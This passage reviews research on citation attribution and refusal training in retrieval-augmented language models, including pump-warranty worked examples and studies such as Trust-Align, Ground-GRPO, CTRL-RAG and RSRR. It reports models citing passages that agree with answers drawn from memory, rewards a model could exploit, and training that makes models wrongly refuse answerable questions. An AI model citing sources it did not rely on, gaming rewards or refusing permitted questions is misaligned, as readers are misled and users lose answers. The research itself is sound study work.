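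Selvam and Ghosh (2026) report the nearest result in *CITECHOICE*. They recorded GPT-5.4's web searches and selected 113 pairs of documents that supported the same fact. They rewrote one document in each pair as continuous prose and again with headings and lists, then had the model answer from each version. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version (95 per cent interval 0.20 to 0.84), while the competing document received about as many either way. It is unclear whether structure made the model more likely to cite a document at all.

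How a source is presented can affect whether it gets the credit, even when another source supports the same fact. Selvam and Ghosh stress that they measured which sources the model visibly credited, not which ones it relied on. They also found that the decision to cite a document changed in 15 per cent of cases when they regenerated the answer from the same input. Anyone who planted words in a commercial system's documents would need repeated runs to separate the effect of the planted words from this variation.

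### Does reliance matter if the claim checks out?

If a reader opens the cited pump warranty, confirms that labour cover lasts twelve months and knows the document is current, the claim is verified. It makes no difference to the reader whether the model took the claim from the warranty or from its training data. People also write from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and readers still accept those references. An answer from training data that matches a document might even deserve more confidence than a copied one, since two sources agree.

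A citation is weaker evidence for an answer when the model chose it because it agreed with that answer. If one passage gives the warranty as twelve months and another as six, a model that learned "twelve" in training can cite the first and omit the second. The reader would find real support for the answer but would not learn that the documents conflict. Still, a reliable warranty document is evidence about the warranty however the model arrived at its answer, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it merely agrees with and did not produce.

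Wallat and colleagues make a stronger argument about readers who can't easily verify the claim. Legal and medical documents are often long and technical, so a reader may accept an answer because its source is reputable. That is reasonable only if the model took the answer from that source. They propose that a model leave out the citation when it answers from memory, or name "model memory" as the source. They acknowledge that the effect of misleading citations on trust needs more testing with real users.

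Whether a model relies on the passage it cites matters most to the people who maintain the system. If the pump's maker cuts labour cover from twelve months to six and updates the passage, a model that uses the passage will give the new term, but one that answers from memory may still give twelve months and cite the updated document. Before the change, both models would have passed every check of whether the cited passage supports the answer.

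## What makes attribution more reliable?

Developers can try to make attribution more reliable by changing the prompt, the answer format, the model's training or the checks run on the answer. These changes may affect how the answer is worded, how well the retrieved passages support its claims, how much the model relies on those passages or how readily it declines to answer. Improving one of these can leave the others unchanged. For example, telling the model to add an attribution phrase changes only the wording.

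### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only the context. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) tested this instruction on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They supplied passages containing a false answer, so a correct answer would probably have come from the model's memory. The models gave the passage's answer to at least 96 per cent of the questions in one collection and 82 to 85 per cent in another, but only 50 to 63 per cent in a third. The instruction therefore doesn't ensure that a model relies on the context.

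Telling a model to decline when the answer is missing has equally uneven results. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) gave four open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters documents without the answer and told them to reply "NO-RES" in such cases. On average, the models did so for 52.0 to 74.9 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. Some failures may have been formatting errors, because the reply counted only inside the required tags. The models Setiawan tested declined almost every unanswerable question when told to abstain, but the Gemini product that Do Rosario and colleagues tested almost never declined despite a similar instruction. Developers therefore have to test the instruction on their own system.

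Telling a model to cite every claim mainly changes the wording of its answers. The tests of reliance showed that a model can cite the wrong passage because a few words match, and that models also cite passages for answers they gave from memory. Citations still make claims easier to check, but the prompt should let the model leave a statement uncited, as Wallat and colleagues propose for answers from memory.

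### Choosing quotations before writing

In a *quotation-first* design, the model selects text from the passages before it writes its answer. For the pump question, it might copy "Labour is covered for twelve months" and then answer. Models can invent quotations, so a program should check that each one appears in the passages. Alternatively, the model can output only a sentence number, and the program can insert the sentence itself, so the quoted words are certain to match the source.

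The design does not guarantee anything about the model's own sentences, so a genuine quotation can appear beside a false claim, as in answer B. The model could also quote a general rule and leave out the exception that follows it. Showing only quotations would prevent false paraphrases but not misleading selection, and readers would have to do any calculations and combine facts themselves.

Choosing the quotation first doesn't rule out post-rationalization, because the model can select a sentence that matches an answer it learned in training. Even if the developer removes the unselected passages from the prompt before the model writes the answer, the model can still use what it learned in training.

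In practice, quotations help mainly by making missing evidence easier to see. A program can delete any sentence without a quotation, which would remove the free shipping claim from answer C unless the model attached an irrelevant quotation to it. A claim is also easier to check against one quoted sentence than against several passages, though the developer still needs an entailment check to do this.

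### Counting refusals

A score based only on citations is a poor measure of whether a system should have answered at all. DeCLaRe Lab's *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* gives the example of a model asked where Barack Obama was born. The documents give his date of birth, his mother's age and his later move to Indonesia, but not his birthplace. The model answers that he was born in Hawaii on 4 August 1961 and cites the document that contains the date.

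The research group argues that earlier citation measures would have accepted this answer. However, a strict entailment check should reject it because the cited document doesn't mention Hawaii. The group's stronger point is that the correct response was to decline, and a refusal makes no claims that need citations. An evaluation therefore has to score refusals separately.

The group's *Trust-Score* averages three scores, for correct answers, appropriate refusals and citations. The refusal score is the average of two F1 scores, one for questions the model should answer and one for questions it should decline, so a model can't do well by answering everything or declining everything. Of the 1,000 test questions from ELI5, a dataset of questions that call for long explanations, the documents contain answers to only 207. A model that answers all 1,000 gets a refusal score of 17 out of 100, and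 a model that declines them all gets 44.

To train models on this behaviour, the group created *Trust-Align*, a set of 19,000 questions, each with documents, a good response and a bad one. The bad responses include unsupported claims, wrong citations, answers to unanswerable questions and refusals of answerable ones. Training GPT-4o on part of the data raised its Trust-Score by 6.2, 23.3 and 7.4 points on three collections. GPT-4o is now much weaker than the leading models, which may benefit less from this training.

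### Rewarding answers, citations and refusals in stages

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to teach the same three skills. Their method, Ground-GRPO, begins with 300 questions that the documents answer. Each response can earn points for using the required format, and a response in the wrong format earns nothing for its content. The content rewards work as follows:

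1. A statement containing the expected answer earns 0.5.
2. If an entailment model finds that the cited documents support that statement, it earns another 0.5. If they do not, it loses 0.5.
3. In a second stage, half of 3,000 questions are unanswerable. On these, a refusal earns between 0.85 and 1 if its wording is close enough to a stock apology, and any other response earns nothing.
4. On answerable questions in the second stage, attempting an answer earns 0.5 in addition to the rewards for correctness and citation.

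A correct statement with a bad citation scores no higher than a wrong one. Models that reasoned before answering improved by an average of 11.5 Trust-Score points, versus 7.0 for versions that answered directly. Two-stage training also beat the second stage alone in seven of nine combinations of model and question set.

Some serious failures do not show up in the averages. The documents contained answers to only 20.7 per cent of the ELI5 questions, and the table shows how many ELI5 questions the direct-answer models answered after training.

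| Model | Questions answered after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 34.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% |

Before training, the Llama model answered only 1 to 4 per cent of the questions in the three main collections. One possible explanation is that the first stage taught it always to answer. If the model tried to answer an unanswerable question in all eight sampled responses, all eight could earn the same reward, and GRPO would have no refusal to reinforce. Sim and colleagues did not test this.

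The reward also has gaps. "The documents do not give the labour term" is a good refusal, but it could score zero because it differs from the stock apology. If answer C mentioned free shipping in a separate sentence, the reward would not penalize it, because the citation check covers only statements containing the expected answer. The reward also doesn't measure whether the model relied on the documents, so an answer from memory gets full marks if the model finds a document that supports it.

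Ground-GRPO did not always help models that had already been trained with Trust-Align. It raised their Trust-Score on ELI5 by about 4 points, but lowered it by 7 to 10 on questions that ask for lists. The researchers suspect that strict rewards taught the models to give one or two safe answers even when the documents contained more.

### Using a short answer to check a long one

A program can easily compare a short answer with the expected one, but it cannot check a long explanation this way. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues address this by having the model write both. They took facts from the Wikidata database and had GPT-4o write a question and a passage for each one, which gave 10,000 training examples without human labelling. Some passages require several steps of reasoning, some include irrelevant material,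 and some state a false fact that the model must follow.

The CANOE method gives a response one point if its short answer matches the expected one and another if it uses the required format. For the third point, the program replaces the original passage with the model's long answer and asks the question again. The long answer earns the point if the model can get the correct short answer from it.

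This last reward was necessary because training on short answers alone made the model copy fragments of text. When asked to summarise a passage about a struggling comedy venue, it replied only "Comedy clubs." Copying also made the automatic faithfulness score meaningless, since a copied fragment can count as supported even when it is useless as a summary.

Training with CANOE raised Llama 3 8B's average score on 11 tasks from 57.4 to 73.6 per cent, ahead of GPT-4o at 65.3. Most of that lead comes from tests that reward the model for repeating a false passage. On four datasets with realistic retrieved passages, CANOE raised the model's accuracy from 44.8 to 51.7 per cent, but GPT-4o scored 57.8. The trained model also scored below GPT-4o for faithfulness on all three kinds of long answer.

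The long-answer reward does not check every claim. Answer C would earn full marks because "Labour is covered for twelve months, and the pump ships free" leads to the correct short answer. Every training example also has an answer, so the model gets no practice in declining to answer.

An example from the study shows how little readers can learn from the opening phrase. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the untrained Qwen model begins "Based on the information provided" and replies that the passages don't contain the answer. The trained model begins "According to the information given," describes a character in the sitcom *Three's Company* shouting "Opa!" as he breaks plates, and suggests that Greeks may say this too. The researchers prefer the second answer, which is more useful but relies on an inference from a sitcom.

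### Rewarding dependence on a document

Neither of those rewards measures whether the model needed the documents. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward answers that become less likely when a document is missing. For each response y, the program calculates its probability with all the documents and again with each supporting document removed in turn. It then uses the document d* whose removal lowers the probability most:

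E(y) = log Pr(y | all documents) − log Pr(y | all documents except d*)

The reward is E(y) divided by the square root of the response's length in tokens, or zero if E(y) is below a threshold. Without an adjustment for length, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers until it reached the maximum length. Dividing by the full length penalized length too much and hindered learning.

Suppose the pump passage raises the probability of "twelve months" from 0.30 to 0.95. Then E is log(0.95/0.30), or about 1.15. If the passage also raises the probability of the misreading "two years" from 0.01 to 0.04, E for that answer is log 4, or about 1.39. The wrong answer gets a higher reward because the reward measures how much the answer depends on the passage, not whether it is correct.

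Tan and colleagues therefore also tested a combined reward, which keeps the likelihood reward if the response contains the expected answer and sets it to zero otherwise. The table compares the rewards on two Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. PRGB is a test that uses placeholders to prevent models from answering from memory. The average covers PRGB and six other collections.

| Training | 8B: average | 8B: PRGB | 30B: average | 30B: PRGB |
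|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 84.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 83.6 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| Reward for correct answers and citations | 83.9 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Likelihood reward | 83.8 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| Combined reward | 85.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 88.9 |

The likelihood reward improved results most on PRGB, as one would expect if it made the models rely more on the documents. The gains were smaller when the models answered without reasoning. These scores measure accuracy, not whether the models cited the documents that influenced them.

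This reward should give little credit to a phrase such as "based on the provided context", because the model is about as likely to write it when one of several documents is missing. But in an example from the paper, document numbers such as "2" and "3" earned high rewards, so a model could earn reward by naming a document as well as by using its contents. Training also requires labels showing which documents support the answer, and extra calculations for every response. If a document is false and the model's memory is right, the reward favours the false answer.

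### Reward models that read the passages

These rewards depend on having an expected answer. For more open questions, developers often use a reward model trained on preferences, but general preference data can train it to rate unsupported answers above proper refusals. On ContextualJudgeBench, a test of how well models judge answers against a context, one general reward model rated the proper refusal higher in only 8 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

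In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues trained reward models on 4,000 pairs of answers to questions with retrieved documents. In each pair, the preferred answer addressed the question and was supported by the documents, while the rejected one was irrelevant or unsupported. When the documents lacked the answer, a refusal was preferred to an attempt. They balanced which language models wrote the preferred and rejected answers, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognising a particular writing style.

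Coman and colleagues' best reward model scored 75.2 per cent on ContextualJudgeBench, compared with 59.7 per cent for the best existing reward model. All four of their models chose the proper refusal in at least 66 per cent of cases. When they trained the same models without the documents, overall scores fell to between 52 and 57 per cent, so the gain depended on the documents.

On another test, RAG-RewardBench, the RAGferee models scored 59 to 63 per cent, while the general reward models scored 67 to 74. Their scores improved when the documents were removed. The researchers conclude that this test mainly measures general preferences and often includes unhelpful documents, but the result could also mean that the RAGferee models handle some documents badly. The researchers used a single language model, DeepSeek-V3, to label the training answers and did not compare its labels with human judgements.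 They have not yet used these reward models to train a system that writes answers, so it is unknown whether such a system would learn to exploit them.

### The price of declining more often

Rajapakse and de Rijke measured the effects of training a model to decline to answer more often. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on questions from BeerQA that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The training set included versions with only the relevant documents, versions with distractors (unhelpful documents on similar subjects) and versions with only distractors. For the last kind, the correct response was "NO-RES".

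They used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. Plain PPO rewarded correct responses, the required format and general writing quality. The researchers' method, RSRR, also used a ranking model to score how relevant the model's reasoning was to the question. The reasoning earned a bonus if it scored higher than every document and lost points if it did not. Because the ranking model scored relevance rather than accuracy, reasoning that wrongly gave two years for the pump's labour cover might still score well.

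The researchers tested the models on BeerQA and three other collections, two of them biomedical. The table gives averages over the four.

| | Original model | Plain PPO | RSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the evidence removed (correct refusals) | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.903 |
| Accuracy with only the relevant documents | 0.431 | 0.485 | 0.544 |
| Accuracy with distractors added | 0.400 | 0.441 | 0.535 |
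| Wrongful refusals with only the relevant documents | 9.94% | 35.88% | 28.22% |
| Wrongful refusals with distractors added | 16.98% | 46.93% | 36.27% |

Plain PPO did best on the unanswerable questions, but on answerable ones it declined more often than RSRR and gave fewer correct answers. RSRR declined answerable questions almost three times as often as the original model, yet its accuracy on them was higher. Many of the added refusals may therefore have replaced wrong answers.

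Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and its documents lack the answer to 200. At the average rates in the table, the original model would answer 75 of those 200 anyway and wrongly refuse 80 of the other 800. With RSRR, it would answer only 19 of the 200 but wrongly refuse 226 of the 800. A hospital might accept this trade-off, but shoppers might stop using an assistant that refused so often.

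The reward helps explain the caution. A correct response gained as many points as a wrong one lost, whether it was an answer or a refusal. If a is the chance that the documents contain the answer and p is the chance that the model then answers correctly, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when ap is greater than 1 − a. With a = 0.6, p has to exceed two-thirds. A weak model can therefore score higher on average by declining, even when the documents probably contain the answer.

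Most of the added refusals came on unfamiliar kinds of question. With only the relevant documents present, RSRR raised wrongful refusals from 7.5 to 8.8 per cent on BeerQA, but from 9.2 to 54.6 per cent on StrategyQA, where the documents often leave a reasoning step unstated. With distractors, the study reported a wrongful refusal rate of 85.6 per cent on StrategyQA and an accuracy of 34.5 per cent. These cannot both be shares of the same set of responses, so it would be unsafe to add the study's accuracy and refusal rates together. Still, the contrast with BeerQA is large enough that developers should measure wrongful refusals on the questions their own users ask.

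### Checking and repairing the finished answer

Developers who cannot retrain a model can still check its answers before users see them. A *verify-and-repair* pipeline splits the draft into claims, tests each one against its cited passage, and deletes, rewrites or withholds those that fail. For answer C, it should delete the claim about free shipping. For answer B, deletion would leave nothing, so it should correct the labour term to twelve months or decline to answer.

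Deleting claims that a checker rejects can do harm when the checker is wrong. If it wrongly rejects 10 per cent of supported claims and its errors are independent, an answer with ten supported claims has a 65 per cent chance of losing at least one. The missing claim might be the condition that makes the rest accurate, such as a rule that an offer applies only to new customers. After deleting anything, the system should therefore check that the remaining text still answers the question.

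Rewriting an unsupported claim keeps more of the answer than deleting it, but the system has to check the new version too. The model may also leave the claim unchanged and cite another passage with similar words. Repeated attempts make an unsupported claim more likely to pass. If the checker wrongly accepts 20 per cent of unsupported claims and its errors are independent, a claim that the model keeps rewriting without fixing has a 67 per cent chance of passing within five checks. Limiting the model to one or two rewrites, then deleting the claim or refusing to answer, reduces this risk.

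Longer answers take more work to check. Ten claims and five passages require 50 comparisons if the program tests every pair, and each rewrite adds more. Checking each claim against only the passage it cites takes ten comparisons, but would reject a true claim that cites the wrong passage. Putting all the passages in one prompt also takes ten checks, each with more text to read. The user has to wait for the checks and rewrites to finish, because a system that displays its draft immediately may have to retract part of it.

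### When the source is false

None of these checks would catch answer D, because the outdated passage supports it. Telling the model to be sceptical is not enough. Jin and colleagues warned models that the context might be misleading and told them to put factual accuracy first. On questions with a false passage, 57.9 per cent of the answers followed the passage and only 25.8 per cent were correct. Qwen2.5 14B correctly answered 91.5 per cent of the questions in one collection without any passage, but only 42.0 per cent with false passages, despite the warning.

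The researchers' own method, Intent-Guided Decoding, compares the model's choices with and without the context. It uses the answer from memory outright if the model strongly prefers it. Otherwise, it adjusts the probability of each possible next token v:

new probability of v ∝ original probability × (probability from context / probability from memory)^λ

A negative λ favours memory and a positive one favours the context. Suppose the model gives the context's answer a probability of 0.6 and the remembered answer 0.4. If the context alone would give these answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and memory alone would give the reverse, setting λ to −0.5 raises the remembered answer's probability from 0.4 to about 0.86.

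With this method, the share of correct answers to questions with false passages rose to 58.3 per cent, and the share that followed the passage fell to 22.5 per cent. When the passages were correct, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the model and collection. The user's instruction determines whether the system initially favours context or memory, so the same system can also follow a document more closely when asked.

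The method can recover a fact only if the model has learned it, so it suits well-known facts but not private documents or recent changes. It would not correct answer D, because a model trained on the old warranty terms would also answer "twelve months."
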